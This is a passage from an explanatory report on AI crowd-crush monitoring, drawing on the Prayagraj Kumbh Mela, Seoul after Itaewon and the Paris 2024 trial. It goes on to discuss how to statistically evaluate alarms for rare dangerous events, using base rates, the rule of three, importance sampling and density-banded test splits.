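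In the early hours of 29 January, the main bathing day, a crush near where the rivers meet killed dozens of people. Another followed at Jhunsi, across the river. Context's *Did AI fail to prevent fatal stampede at India's Kumbh festival?* (2025) has the clearest public account of what the system had shown, from an unnamed senior administrator. The administrator said the cameras had sent timely alerts about surges "from every junction", but there were "not enough policemen on the ground" to prevent a jam. A police official, also unnamed, said the second crush began while officers were rushing to the first, and few were left to control it.

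On this account, detection and alerting worked, but the response on the ground failed. That is plausible given the staffing. ThePrint reported more than 60,000 personnel on the ground, but if they worked in three shifts across 4,000 hectares, there were only about five per hectare at any time. At an average density of 4 people per square metre, a hectare holds 40,000 people, or 8,000 for each officer.

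Nobody seems to have published a log of the alerts, so outsiders cannot check when they came or what they contained. Alerts from every junction may also have been of little use, because they would not have shown where to send a limited number of police. The continuous alarms from the early systems at Mina had the same problem.

The Indian civil-liberties group PUCL (2025) blames the control room instead. It concludes that the cameras failed to detect bottlenecks and that officers watching the feeds did not act on surges, but it gives no control-room records or operator statements to support either claim. Its investigators spoke to one eyewitness to the first crush, 13 eyewitnesses to the second, and several journalists.

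PUCL has better evidence about the last step. The group says most of the festival's 30 pontoon bridges were closed to ordinary pilgrims, although its own figures for how many were open range from 2 to 18. Women who survived the second crush said police had pushed people back from one bridge while crowds arrived from two directions. Another bridge was closed for religious processions. Police then used batons, and the lights went out. If so many bridges were closed, control-room staff who believed every alert would still have had few places to send people.

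The state government set up a three-member judicial commission and gave it a month, according to The Daily Guardian's *Commission starts probe into stampede* (2025). The commission does not seem to have published any findings. The head of the control centre told Context that after the festival, "we will see where it was right and where it was wrong", but no such review of the AI seems to be public. The Tribune reported that the authorities were already saying in February, before the festival had ended, that the system would help avoid similar tragedies.

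Even the number of deaths is in dispute.

| Source | Deaths |
| --- | --- |
| State government, 29 January 2025 | 30 |
| State government, 19 February 2025 | 37, including 7 at Jhunsi |
| Newslaundry, an Indian news site, February 2025 | At least 79 |
| BBC, June 2025 | At least 82 |

Beyond the official 37 deaths, the BBC found 26 for which families had received part of the compensation in cash and 18 for which they had received nothing. These figures add up to 81, but Kumar's *Mahakumbh stampede* (2025) and The Wire's *At least 82 killed in Mahakumbh stampede* both give the BBC's total as at least 82. The higher counts are more credible than the official one because reporters traced individual families, and officials had paid some of those families.

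The official figure for Jhunsi looks especially low. PUCL cites a newspaper report that by April the city had issued 50 death certificates for victims, at least 34 of them in the Jhunsi zone. The zone may cover more than the site of the second crush. But if most of the victims died at that site, the police had few officers left for the deadlier crush.

### Seoul after Itaewon

The crush in Itaewon on 29 October 2022 killed 159 people in an alley 3.2 metres wide, according to Daum's *Seoul to implement alert system to manage overcrowded areas* (2023). A member of the public completed the first two steps without AI by calling the police nearly four hours before the first report of the accident, but the authorities did not make the alley safe.

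Seoul responded to its Halloween crowd crush by automating warnings. From 27 October 2023, software connected to street cameras counted people and alerted the city government, ward offices, fire authorities and police, according to The Star's *Seoul to adopt crowd alert to avoid repeat of Halloween tragedy* (2023). An alert that includes a measured density may be easier to believe than a worried caller, and the warning no longer depends on one person passing it on. However, when several organisations receive the same alert, each may assume another will act.

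The city planned to have 909 cameras at 71 sites by the end of 2023, the South China Morning Post reported. Officials would monitor 16 areas more closely and step in when the density reached 3 people per square metre. About 150 volunteers took part in a drill. At 3 people per square metre, they would fill only 50 square metres, so the drill could test whether an alert arrived and staff responded, but not whether the software could count the people in a packed street.

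Other parts of the city chose different thresholds. The Asia Business Daily described electronic signs at Gangnam Station, and its article *Real-time Monitoring of High-Density Crowds in Busy Districts like Yongsan-gu Itaewon* described the plan for Itaewon's district.

| System, 2023 | Density (people per square metre) | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul's 16 priority areas | 3 | Officials prepare to disperse people |
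| Gangnam Station | 3 to 4 | Yellow sign, "Slightly Crowded" |
| Gangnam Station | 5 or more | Red sign and loudspeaker announcements |
| Itaewon's district | About 6 | Announcements and electronic billboards warn the public |

These reports do not specify whether the figures are local values or averages over an area. If the 6 is an average over a whole street, the warning would come too late for many people to act on it.

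Setting the alert at 3 rather than 6 people per square metre can also give staff more time. A 20-metre stretch of an alley as narrow as the one in Itaewon has an area of 64 square metres. If one more person per second enters than leaves, the average density rises from 3 to 6 in just over three minutes, so staff would get the alert that much earlier with the lower threshold.

Seoul seems to have chosen its first thresholds before it had a common basis for them. The city looked for a contractor only in April 2024, to develop a crowd density map and a safety index that it wanted to base standards on (The Asia Business Daily's *Prepare for Crowds and Vehicles at Festivals*).

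The most promising change is in the decision step. For Halloween 2025, Itaewon's district divided crowding into four levels and linked them to actions agreed with the police, the fire service and the metro operator. At the second level, staff would ask people to keep right in certain places. At the third, the metro station would use separate entrances and exits, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yongsan District Implements Four-Stage Crowd Management for a Safe Halloween in Itaewon*. With this plan, an official who receives an alert does not have to work out a response or negotiate it with the other three organisations.

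The published results are mostly reports that nothing went wrong. The Asia Business Daily's *Halloween Late Night 50,000 Gathered in Hongdae* credits AI with preventing accidents in another nightlife district in 2023, when the crowd was about twice its usual size. But the district also had 1,710 staff, or one for every 29 people. The plan for Itaewon in 2025 called for 141 cameras and more than 1,300 staff. The staff may have kept people safe without the software, and there seems to be no public, independent evaluation that could separate the effects of the two.

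### Paris 2024

France provides much better evidence. A law passed for the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games allowed the police, transport operators and local authorities to test AI on video from large events, and required a committee (the Comité d'évaluation) to evaluate the results. The committee visited control rooms and published *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). Some of its members represented the services using the software, and those services supplied most of the statistics, so the committee was not completely separate from the trial.

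The trial covered 33 events between April and December 2024, with up to about 800 cameras in around 70 places, and cost just under €900,000. The users were the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes. Nearly all the evidence concerns software from one company, Wintics, because only Cannes used a different supplier.

The table summarises the committee's findings for each function. The RATP figures are from the Olympics and the police figures from the Paralympics.

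| What the software looked for | Result |
| --- | --- |
| People or vehicles in a forbidden area | Fairly reliable and the most useful function. RATP had 1,222 correct alerts and 324 false ones |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Fairly reliable. The police had 21 alerts, none of them false |
| High crowd density | Fairly reliable, but no alert required an intervention |
| Sudden crowd movements | Too few alerts to judge |
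| Abandoned objects | Unreliable. RATP had 42 correct alerts and 151 false ones, and the software sometimes mistook seated people for objects |
| Firearms | Tested only in Cannes. Bag straps and pushchairs caused false alarms |
| Fires | Very poor. The software confused fires with illuminated signs and reflections of the sun |
| People who had fallen | Very poor. In one case it mistook a pavement for a person |

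About nine in ten density alerts were correct. RATP had 346 alerts, of which 41 were false, and the police had 401, of which 42 were false. All five of SNCF's were correct. But "correct" only means that the density had passed a threshold the operator had chosen. RATP staff considered just one of their alerts relevant enough to pass on to the command post.

Operators often set the threshold high to avoid disturbing their staff, for example at more than ten people with a density above 5 per square metre. The Comité d'évaluation says this is why the software detected no excessive density at the Cannes Film Festival. The software also had trouble counting people who stood very close together, especially when the police had mounted their cameras high up.

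A high share of correct alerts also does not show how many dangerous situations the software missed. To measure that, people would have had to watch the same video and note what the software missed, but operators rarely did this even for a sample. SNCF did check one known case, trouble at the Gare de Lyon station in Paris on 30 July 2024. None of the cameras set up to measure density could have captured any overcrowding there, so a better algorithm would have made no difference.

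Two other functions could in principle help to detect a crush. One was meant to detect people rapidly gathering or scattering, which suits a crowd rush better than a crush. RATP set its speed threshold so high that it received no alerts during the Olympics. The other, which was meant to detect people who had fallen, would be more valuable because falls probably caused most of the deaths at Duisburg. It did so badly in early tests that the Paris police did not use it during operations. A person lying under others in a packed crowd is also much harder to see than one on an open pavement.

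### What the Paris operators did with the alerts

Too many alerts can overwhelm the person who has to judge them. At the Cannes Film Festival, the software produced 37,194 alarms over 12 days, about two per minute around the clock, with only one officer per shift to handle them. Officers dealt with 25,639 alarms, and none of those required sending anyone to intervene. When Cannes raised its alarm thresholds for later events, the workload became manageable.

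Some of the difficulty came from how the software presented alerts. It named the type of event but did not mark where in the image the event had happened, so operators had to search for the cause. RATP would have liked a marker, but SNCF preferred its staff to examine the whole image without being influenced by the software. Police operators wanted alerts to make a sound, because they had to keep watching the screen to notice them.

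Despite these problems, many users liked the system. Five of six SNCF video operators wanted the trials to continue, and RATP halved the time it took to respond to an alert. But a police officer called the technology "perhaps the future, not the present".

SNCF also considered in advance whether staff could respond to an alert. It did not use the software in stations that staff would take too long to reach, because anyone crossing the tracks would be gone by then. It also did not use the software near the Stade de France, the main Olympic stadium, where stations already had plenty of staff. At Prayagraj, if the unnamed administrator is right, the authorities had alerts from places where they had too few police to respond.

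Very few alerts led to an intervention that would not have happened otherwise. The Comité d’évaluation lists one by the Paris police, seven by SNCF (mostly for people in forbidden areas) and a few by RATP. The police also reported that 55 of their 431 alerts during the Paralympics prompted the command room to act, but did not break this figure down by function or explain what the actions were.

The committee thinks staff on the spot would have reacted without an alert if a crowd had become dangerously dense. This is likely at a ticket gate surrounded by stewards, but less certain in general, because someone standing in a crowd cannot see how many people are arriving at the back.

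French officials drew different conclusions from the trial. The Paris police chief told parliament that the system had "proved its usefulness", according to Security Today's *France considers extending AI surveillance beyond Paris 2024*. The Sénat, the upper house, found the results too limited to justify either keeping the technology or abandoning it. A mission of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, attributed the security of the Games mainly to long preparation and an unprecedented number of staff. Dumortier (2026), a lawyer at France's human rights commission, emphasises in *Les libertés à l’épreuve des JO* that neither parliament nor the committee found a significant contribution from the AI.

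The Sénat's conclusion fits the evidence best. The trial showed that the software could count moderately dense crowds but added little where police were already everywhere. It could not show whether the software would help at an understaffed event where a crush was developing, because no such event took place.

### Would better detection help?

Cities are buying AI crowd-monitoring systems without waiting to learn whether models built on ordinary crowds can predict crushes. In June 2026 Mumbai approved a pilot to monitor crowds at major tourist and religious sites before Ganeshotsav, a Hindu festival held that September (Pudhari News' *AI Monitoring* (2026)). The city does not seem to have published any results yet.

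A large event without deaths is weak evidence that AI monitoring works, although the systems' operators cite such events. Most large events are safe without AI, and organisers usually change other things at the same time. The Press Information Bureau (2025) reported that for a later bathing day at Prayagraj, the authorities banned most vehicles from the festival area and closed the nearest railway station. Those measures, rather than the cameras, could explain any improvement in safety that day.

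Critics reply that crushes often happen after people have ignored a warning, a problem better detection would not solve. Itaewon supports this view, and so does Prayagraj if the unnamed administrator's account is correct. But this evidence comes only from disasters. Police also receive calls about crowding on nights when nothing happens, and nobody studies those calls afterwards, so a warning that looks obvious in hindsight may have resembled dozens of harmless ones at the time.

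Better detection could help with this problem. If the person who took the first call about the alley in Itaewon had been able to see on a screen how dense the crowd was and how fast the density was rising, the call might have been easier to believe. Cameras can also cover places that nobody has called about. They cannot open a closed bridge or supply missing officers, so the critics are right about those failures, but they are too pessimistic about failures where a more convincing warning could have helped.

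AI monitoring could even make the last step harder by taking officers off the ground. Journalists interviewed by PUCL thought that the organisers at Prayagraj had relied too much on drones and cameras and put too few officers on the ground, though nobody has shown that the cameras led to fewer officers. In Cannes, only municipal police officers could legally operate the software, so every shift took an officer off the streets during a busy event.

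Some planners want to bypass the control room and advise people directly. *AI Agents for Kumbh Mela* (Dhavse, Gedam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a personal AI agent for every pilgrim at the next Kumbh Mela, in Nashik in 2027. Its contributors include the official in charge of that festival. The agent might persuade people to choose another route or come later, which would reduce crowding before it became dangerous. It would be little help once a crush had begun. Survivors of the second crush at Prayagraj said they had been packed too tightly to take out their phones, even to use them as torches.

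The authorities at Prayagraj could do the most to show which step failed by publishing the time and place of each alert from the night of 28 to 29 January, along with when bridges closed and officers received orders. If the alerts came late or from the wrong places, better software might have saved lives. If they were early and accurate, the money would have been better spent on officers and open bridges.

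## How many cases a test needs

Even a complete log of the alerts at Prayagraj would cover only one deadly night. To find out how often an alarm works, evaluators need many events, and enough of them have to be crushes.

### How often fatal crushes happen

Claudio Feliciani of the University of Tokyo and colleagues searched press reports for crowd accidents that killed at least one person or injured at least ten. They found 281 between 1900 and 2019, according to one researcher's university (UNSW, 2023). The number rose from about three a year in the 1990s to nearly 12 a year in the 2010s. A separate paper, *How crowd accidents are reported in the news media* (Feliciani, Corbetta and colleagues, 2023), puts the deaths from 2010 to 2019 at more than 4,500.

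Part of the rise probably comes from the internet and social media, which make accidents easier to find. The international press also gives more attention to accidents in countries with a large English-language press, such as India and the United States.

Other researchers get different counts. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics of crowd disaster*, found 293 disasters between 1989 and 2021, more than Feliciani's team had found in 120 years. They complain that earlier databases lack clear rules about what to include. *ON THIS DAY*, on the website Working With Crowds, has reports on more than 800 incidents, but these include fires and collapsing structures. An update of Feliciani's database, *List of crowd accidents from 1900 to 2024*, drops accidents without deaths and still adds 132 that the first version lacked. At 12 accidents a year, the five extra years would account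 for only about 60 of these, so the first version had probably missed dozens.

Dubroca-Voisin (2023), in *How to Navigate Crowd Crushes History*, merged six such lists and found that each contained between 14 and 59 per cent of the merged total. Every list had crushes that none of the others had. If the count of 12 a year is only as complete as the best of these lists, the true number is at least 20 a year. The undercount may be smaller for recent years, because the lists mostly miss older and smaller crushes. Dubroca-Voisin also found no steady rise in the number of crushes relative to the world's population.

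A base rate also needs a denominator, the number of events at which a crush could have happened, and nobody counts the events that end safely. It isn't even clear what counts as one event. A 45-day festival could be one event or 45, and each of a busy station's two daily rush hours could count too. With 20 fatal crushes a year, the base rate is 1 in 1,000 if the world has 20,000 large gatherings a year, and 1 in a million if it has 20 million. Either figure would be a poor guide to an unusually dangerous place, such as the stoning site in Mina before its redesign.

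### Why a useless system can be 99.9 per cent accurate

Suppose a company monitors 10,000 events and 10 of them end in a fatal crush. These figures are invented, and the real share of gatherings that end in a fatal crush is probably far lower. The table compares a system that always reports "safe" with an alarm that catches 95 per cent of crushes and has a false alarm rate of 2 per cent.

| | Crushes detected, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 9,990 safe events | Accuracy (per cent) |
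| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "safe" | 0 | 0 | 99.9 |
| Alarm | 9.5 | 200 | 98.0 |

The useless system has the higher accuracy. When the alarm goes off, it is correct only 4.5 per cent of the time, or for 9.5 of about 209 alarms.

When the alarm goes off, the chance of a crush rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 22, and if it stays silent, the chance falls to about 1 in 20,000. At a site as dangerous as Mina was before the redesign, with crushes in four years out of nine, 97 per cent of the same system's alarms would be correct.

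The false alarm rate of 2 per cent applies to whole events. If software checks the crowd once a minute for five hours and each check has a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, staff will get about six false alarms at each safe event. A vendor's false alarm rate is therefore of little use to a buyer unless the vendor states whether it is per event or per check.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its "area under the curve", the probability that it gives a randomly chosen dangerous case a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) notes that this measure can mislead when one kind of case is rare. The alarm in the table would have an area of about 0.97 out of 1. That figure would be the same if crushes were a thousand times rarer, even though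 nearly all the alarm's warnings would then be false.

Salako and Muhammad also show why records should list misses and false alarms separately. In their example, a safety monitor in a self-driving car makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. If the log recorded only "four failures", a reader couldn't tell whether all four were misses. They found that even assessors who try to make cautious allowances for such gaps can end up dangerously optimistic.

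Sometimes nobody can tell whether an alarm was false. If staff close a gate after an alarm and nobody dies, they may have prevented a crush or reacted to nothing. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem in cars, where a safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary. Engineers can simulate what would have happened otherwise, but the answer then depends on the simulation.

### What a clean record proves

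A system with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n independent events without a failure. That chance falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. So after n events without a failure, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which they call the rule of three. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this confidence means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. That is different from a 95 per cent probability that the system is good enough.

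To show that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company therefore needs about 30,000 events without a failure. At one event a day, this would take 82 years. If the system fails once, the company needs about 47,000 events in total.

Even a record of 30,000 events without a failure may reveal little about crushes, because nearly all the events would be safe. If one event in 100,000 ends in a crush, a system that always reports "safe" has a 74 per cent chance of achieving that record.

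Evaluators who want to know how often an alarm misses a crush have to test it on crushes. The table gives the number of crushes they need for 95 per cent confidence.

| Miss rate to be shown | Crushes needed if the alarm detects all of them | Crushes needed if it misses one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10 per cent | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5 per cent | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1 per cent | 299 | 473 |

At 12 serious crowd accidents a year worldwide, 29 crushes would take nearly two and a half years to occur, and the same system would have to be running at every one. The most detailed published analyses of crowd movement before a fatal crush use video from two disasters, Mina in 2006 and Duisburg in 2010. Detecting both would rule out only a miss rate above 78 per cent. Mina could not count as a test of crowd pressure, because researchers used that crush to set the threshold.

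### Why more of the same data may not help

These bounds hold only if the test events are independent and come from the same conditions in which people will use the system. A company can violate independence without noticing. If it cuts footage from one station camera into 30,000 clips, a fault that depends on the camera angle will affect all of them or none, so the clips are closer to one test than to 30,000. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study what assessors can still claim when test results may depend on each other.

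The rule of three also requires the test cases to represent the cases met in use, and they don't if every test falls on one side of a transition. Suppose a system never fails in loose crowds but fails in half of dense ones, and one event in 1,000 has a dense crowd. A company tests the system at a million events where the crowd stays loose and finds no failures. The rule of three puts the failure rate below 3 in a million, but the rate in use is 500 in a million.

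The company would have learned more from 6,000 events chosen at random from all those where people will use the system. About six would have reached the dense regime, and the test would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. Testing more loose crowds would only have tightened the bound for loose crowds.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warned in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that nobody could calculate how reliable software would be in one environment from tests in another. They wrote that engineers did not even know how to measure how stressful an environment is for software. Density is an obvious candidate for such a measure in crowds, but the Pamplona recordings show that density alone does not determine how a crowd moves.

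### Why testing cannot prove very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about equipment such as aircraft controls, which may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. They asked what an observer who knows nothing else about a program can conclude after it has run for some time without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the time it has already run. When t equals t₀, this is one half. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must first watch the program run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. By the same rule, a crowd alarm that has worked at 100 festivals has only an even chance of getting through the next 100 without a failure.

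Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, came to a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

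Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the common faults appear first and the remaining ones are increasingly rare. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend for six programs and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

They allow one exception, for systems that rarely have to make a decision but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 1.3 years. This exception does not help with a crowd alarm, because although a computer can replay an evening's video in minutes, there are too few crushes to replay.

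Crowd alarms also don't need to be nearly as reliable as aircraft controls. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk if human surgeons often fail at the same task. Similarly, an alarm that misses one crush in ten could save many lives if control rooms now miss more than that.

### Evidence from outside the test

Engineers can test a system less if they already have good reasons to trust it. Zhao and colleagues developed a method for this that requires only a partial belief, such as "we are 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000". It assumes the least favourable set of probabilities that fits this belief.

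Suppose the engineers need to be 95 per cent sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. In the worst case, a good system's rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 and a bad one's is just over 1 in 10,000. The odds that the system is good start at 9 to 1, and n events without a failure multiply them by about e^(0.00009n). To be 95 per cent sure, the engineers need odds of 19 to 1, which takes about 8,300 events without a failure. If they start out only 50 per cent sure, they need about 32,700, slightly more than the rule of three requires.

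The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the belief, which engineers have to justify. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car and that engineers can check by conventional means. The closest equivalent for crowds may be a counter at the gate that stops entry when the site is full. Engineers would find it much harder to justify 90 per cent confidence in software that has to recognise a developing crush, because models of dense crowds differ on what causes the motion.

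A developer's record is not enough either. If a company's previous five systems all worked and we know nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of 6 in 7 that the next one will work. Even this figure holds only if the new system is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity in software.

Near misses are another source of evidence. Milad Haghani, one of the researchers behind the accident database, told UNSW that crowd professionals at events regularly see near misses, which may get no publicity. *Crowd near miss 2021-2040*, from Working With Crowds, includes the 2021 European football championship final at Wembley, when people without tickets tried to break into the stadium.

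If there are 50 near misses for every fatal crush, evaluators could collect 29 near misses far sooner than 29 fatal crushes. They could use the near misses to test whether an alarm detects people losing control of their movement. But they would still not know whether it detects the further steps that lead to deaths, such as people falling into a pile.

### Making rare cases frequent

Engineers can simulate as many crushes as they like. They usually use importance sampling, in which they make the rare causes of a crush common in the simulation and then correct the results for that change.

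Suppose a crush happens at a simulated festival only when three independent things coincide: sudden rain (1 event in 20), a blocked exit (1 in 100) and a radio failure (1 in 50). This happens once in 100,000 events, so engineers would need about 100,000 simulations, on average, to see one crush. If they raise the probability of each cause to one half, one run in eight ends in a crush.

To correct for this, they multiply each crush by the real probability of its causes divided by the artificial one:

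(0.05/0.5) × (0.01/0.5) × (0.02/0.5) = 0.00008

In 8,000 runs, the engineers get about 1,000 crushes, or one eighth. One eighth of 0.00008 is 1 in 100,000, so the method gives the right frequency. If the alarm misses 50 of the crushes, its miss rate is 5 per cent and an undetected crush happens once in two million events. Without importance sampling, the engineers would need about two million runs to see one miss.

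Splitting is better suited to a danger that builds up in stages. Suppose a simulated crowd at 3 people per square metre has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching 5, then a 1 in 10 chance of reaching 7, then a 1 in 10 chance that people fall into a pile. Engineers start 1,000 runs, and about 100 reach 5. They save these, make ten copies of each and let the copies continue with different random events, then do the same with the runs that reach 7. After 3,000 runs they have about 100 crushes. Without splitting, they would need about 100,000 runs to get that many.

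Both methods correct for how often the engineers create dangerous conditions, but not for errors in what the simulated crowd does next. If the real chance of a pile at 7 people per square metre is 1 in 2, the simulation underestimates the risk of a crush by a factor of five. More runs would reduce the random error in the estimate but wouldn't correct this one. The estimated miss rate can also be wrong, because an alarm that looks for loops will do well in a simulator that produces loops before every crush, whether or not real crowds move that way.

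The simulator must therefore be right about dense crowds, where researchers have the least data to check it. Salako and Muhammad note that tests of self-driving cars that use importance sampling typically need a validated simulation too. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back at their earlier paper and write that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt now is whether engineers can trust the test equipment and their method of deciding which answers are correct.

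Engineers could at least test the same alarm in several existing dense-crowd simulators, which assume different mechanisms. If it detected the crushes in all of them, the result would depend less on which mechanism is right. If it worked in only one, they would know to measure whether real crowds follow that simulator's mechanism.

### When an alarm that is usually wrong is worth having

An alarm that is correct 4.5 per cent of the time can still be worth having if responding to it is cheap. Let p be the probability that an alarm is correct, C the cost of responding to a false one, and L the loss that staff prevent by responding to a correct one. Responding pays off on average when

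p × L > (1 − p) × C

When p is 4.5 per cent, there are 21 false alarms for every correct one, so L must be at least 21 times C.

Suppose staff respond to each alarm by slowing entry for 15 minutes, which costs the organiser €10,000. The 200 false alarms then cost €2 million, or about €210,000 for each crush detected. If slowing entry prevents deaths in only one of five detected crushes, the cost is about €1 million for each deadly crush prevented, which many authorities would pay.

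If staff instead evacuate the site at a cost of €1 million each time, the false alarms cost about €21 million for each crush detected. An evacuation can also injure people, especially if they rush for a narrow gate, as visitors reportedly did in Kolkata.

The base rate matters as much as the cost of responding. If only one event in 10,000 ends in a crush, there are 210 false alarms for each correct one, and even slowing entry costs €2.1 million for each crush detected.

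These calculations assume that staff take the 200th false alarm as seriously as the first, which is unlikely. A second check can help. Suppose an operator looks at the video after each alarm, dismisses nine in ten of the false ones and accepts nine in ten of the correct ones. About 8.6 correct alarms and 20 false ones remain, so 30 per cent are now correct, and L has to be only 2.3 times C. But the system and operator together miss about 1.4 of the ten crushes, instead of 0.5. The second check helps only if the operator can see something the software cannot. If both judge the crowd from the same blurred picture, they are likely to make the same mistakes.

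## Testing AI decision support for rare dangerous conditions

Buyers can find such weaknesses before relying on an alarm only if they design the test to look for them. In an invented example, a railway company is considering an alarm for a busy underground platform. The software analyses the camera feeds and warns the control room when staff should slow entry at the ticket gates. The vendor recorded 40,000 ten-minute periods, about a year of opening hours, then trained the software on a random half and tested it on the rest. Experienced supervisors watched the test recordings and marked the periods when staff should have slowed entry. The alarm matched their judgement in 99.6 per cent of the test periods.

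| Average density on the platform (people per square metre) | Test periods | Periods when staff should have slowed entry | Of these, detected | False alarms | Accuracy (per cent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 | 16,000 | 0 | – | 16 | 99.9 |
| 1 to 3 | 3,960 | 10 | 9 | 40 | 99.0 |
| 3 to 5 | 40 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 65 |
| Above 5 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| All | 20,000 | 30 | 17 | 58 | 99.6 |

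The overall score is excellent because the platform was nearly empty in four fifths of the periods. A system that never raised an alarm would have scored 99.85 per cent. Between 3 and 5 people per square metre, the alarm missed 12 of the 20 dangerous periods. The vendor has no recordings above 5 people per square metre.

### The range of conditions, and a score for each band

The vendor should first state the conditions in which it built and tested the alarm, including crowd density as a figure. A label is too vague, since the band that Alia and colleagues called "very high density" ended at 2.2 people per square metre. Any head count should come with the area in view. In the overview of data sets by Finet and colleagues, recordings from a shopping mall average 102 people per frame and those from the Lyon festival average 59, but without the areas nobody can tell which crowd was denser.

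The statement also has to cover what people are doing. The Duisburg simulation assumed everyone would keep walking, so it became useless once they stopped. For the station, the vendor could state that it recorded passengers waiting for trains, with all exits open, at average densities of up to 5 people per square metre. A platform with a blocked exit would be outside that range even at 2 people per square metre.

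No such list can be complete, and Gu's group stressed that density alone does not determine how a crowd moves. But an incomplete list still helps control room staff. If they know that the vendor never tested the alarm with a blocked exit, they have a reason to send someone to the platform when one is blocked.

Within the stated range, the vendor should report a separate score for each density band, because an overall score can hide a failure in the densest band. In the Lyon data, Social LSTM's position errors were smallest in the band where the pedestrians in its predictions collided most often.

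Twenty dangerous periods are a small sample for judging the dense band. Detecting 8 of them fits any real detection rate from about 19 to 64 per cent, and the uncertainty is even larger if several periods come from the same evening. But even 64 per cent would be poor, and merging the bands would only hide the problem. The company should fix the boundaries between bands before the test, so that nobody can move them to improve a score. It should also ask for results from individual places. Korbmacher and colleagues found smaller errors in one outdoor scene with 0.27 people per square metre than in another with 0.14, so something other than density made the sparser scene harder to predict.

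### Holding out whole evenings and whole regimes

The vendor's random split makes even the weak result in the dense band look better than it is. The year's recordings contain about 80 periods above 3 people per square metre, all from 12 evenings with football matches or cancelled trains. If the test includes the period from 18:10 to 18:20 on one of these evenings, the software may have trained on the ten-minute periods just before and after it.

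*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes the same problem with a model that generates rainstorms. The researchers withheld storms by severity, because a random split may put equally extreme storms in the training and test sets, and so cannot show whether the model can produce storms more extreme than those it trained on. They fixed the rule before generating any storms, so they could not have tuned the model to match the withheld ones. They report that the generated storms agreed with the withheld ones, which suggests that a model can pass such a test.

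The railway company could ask for two further tests, using all 40 dangerous periods above 3 people per square metre.

| Recordings left out of training | Dangerous periods detected, out of 40 |
| --- | --- |
| One crowded evening at a time, which then serves as the test | 12 |
| Everything above 3 people per square metre | 6 |

The first result, 30 per cent, is the best estimate of how the alarm would perform on the next crowded evening. Above 5 people per square metre, the crowd would again be denser than any in the alarm's training data, and the only indication of how the alarm might perform there is the second result, 15 per cent.

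The same rule applies to disasters, so a vendor who uses the crowd pressure threshold from Mina has to test it on another crush.

The vendor can withhold the rarest recordings from copies of the software made for the test, then train the final product on every recording, so the product still gets the data it needs most. The weather models show how valuable such data can be. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the two DeepMind models, which had trained on strong storms, had a larger advantage over the physics-based ensemble near cyclones than across the globe. The final station alarm will probably be better than the test copies, but the vendor will have no unused recordings of dense evenings left to check this.

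### Scoring decisions instead of average error

The Paris transport operator considered only one of its 346 density alerts worth passing on, although about nine in ten were correct. A useful score must therefore count the alerts that lead to a better decision in time. If slowing entry takes four minutes to thin out the platform, an alarm one minute before the danger is almost as bad as none. If three of the eight detections in the dense band came too late, the alarm would have given a useful warning in 5 of 20 dangerous periods.

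The score also has to count interruptions. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) tested warnings for OpenVLA, an AI model that controls robots. The signals separated failed runs from successful ones well, but the system gave 3.3 to 6.1 separate warnings per trouble-free run, although a warning was active less than 5 per cent of the time. The researchers had used the same trouble-free runs to set the threshold, so new runs could produce more warnings.

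Supervisors may disagree about when staff should have slowed entry, which makes this score less objective than a distance in metres. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that pathologists also often disagree about a diagnosis, and suggests using as the reference a consensus of several experts or, where possible, what later happened to the patient. The railway company could have two supervisors judge each recording separately, without seeing the alarm's output, and publish how often they disagree. If they disagree about a third of the dense periods, a claim that the alarm is 95 per cent accurate in those periods would mean little.

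### Can software recognise an unfamiliar crowd?

Sun and colleagues trained a weather network on data without strong storms, and it gave no sign that its forecasts for such storms were unreliable. Ideally, a crowd alarm would detect when a crowd is unlike any in its training data and abstain, leaving the decision to staff.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual methods cannot reliably detect when an input is of a new kind. Some measure how uncertain a network is about which of its known categories fits. Others measure how far the network's internal representation of an input is from those of its training examples. Neither measures whether the input is of a new kind. A network trained only to distinguish cats from dogs may confidently classify an aeroplane as one of the two if the plane has a feature that the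 network uses to tell them apart.

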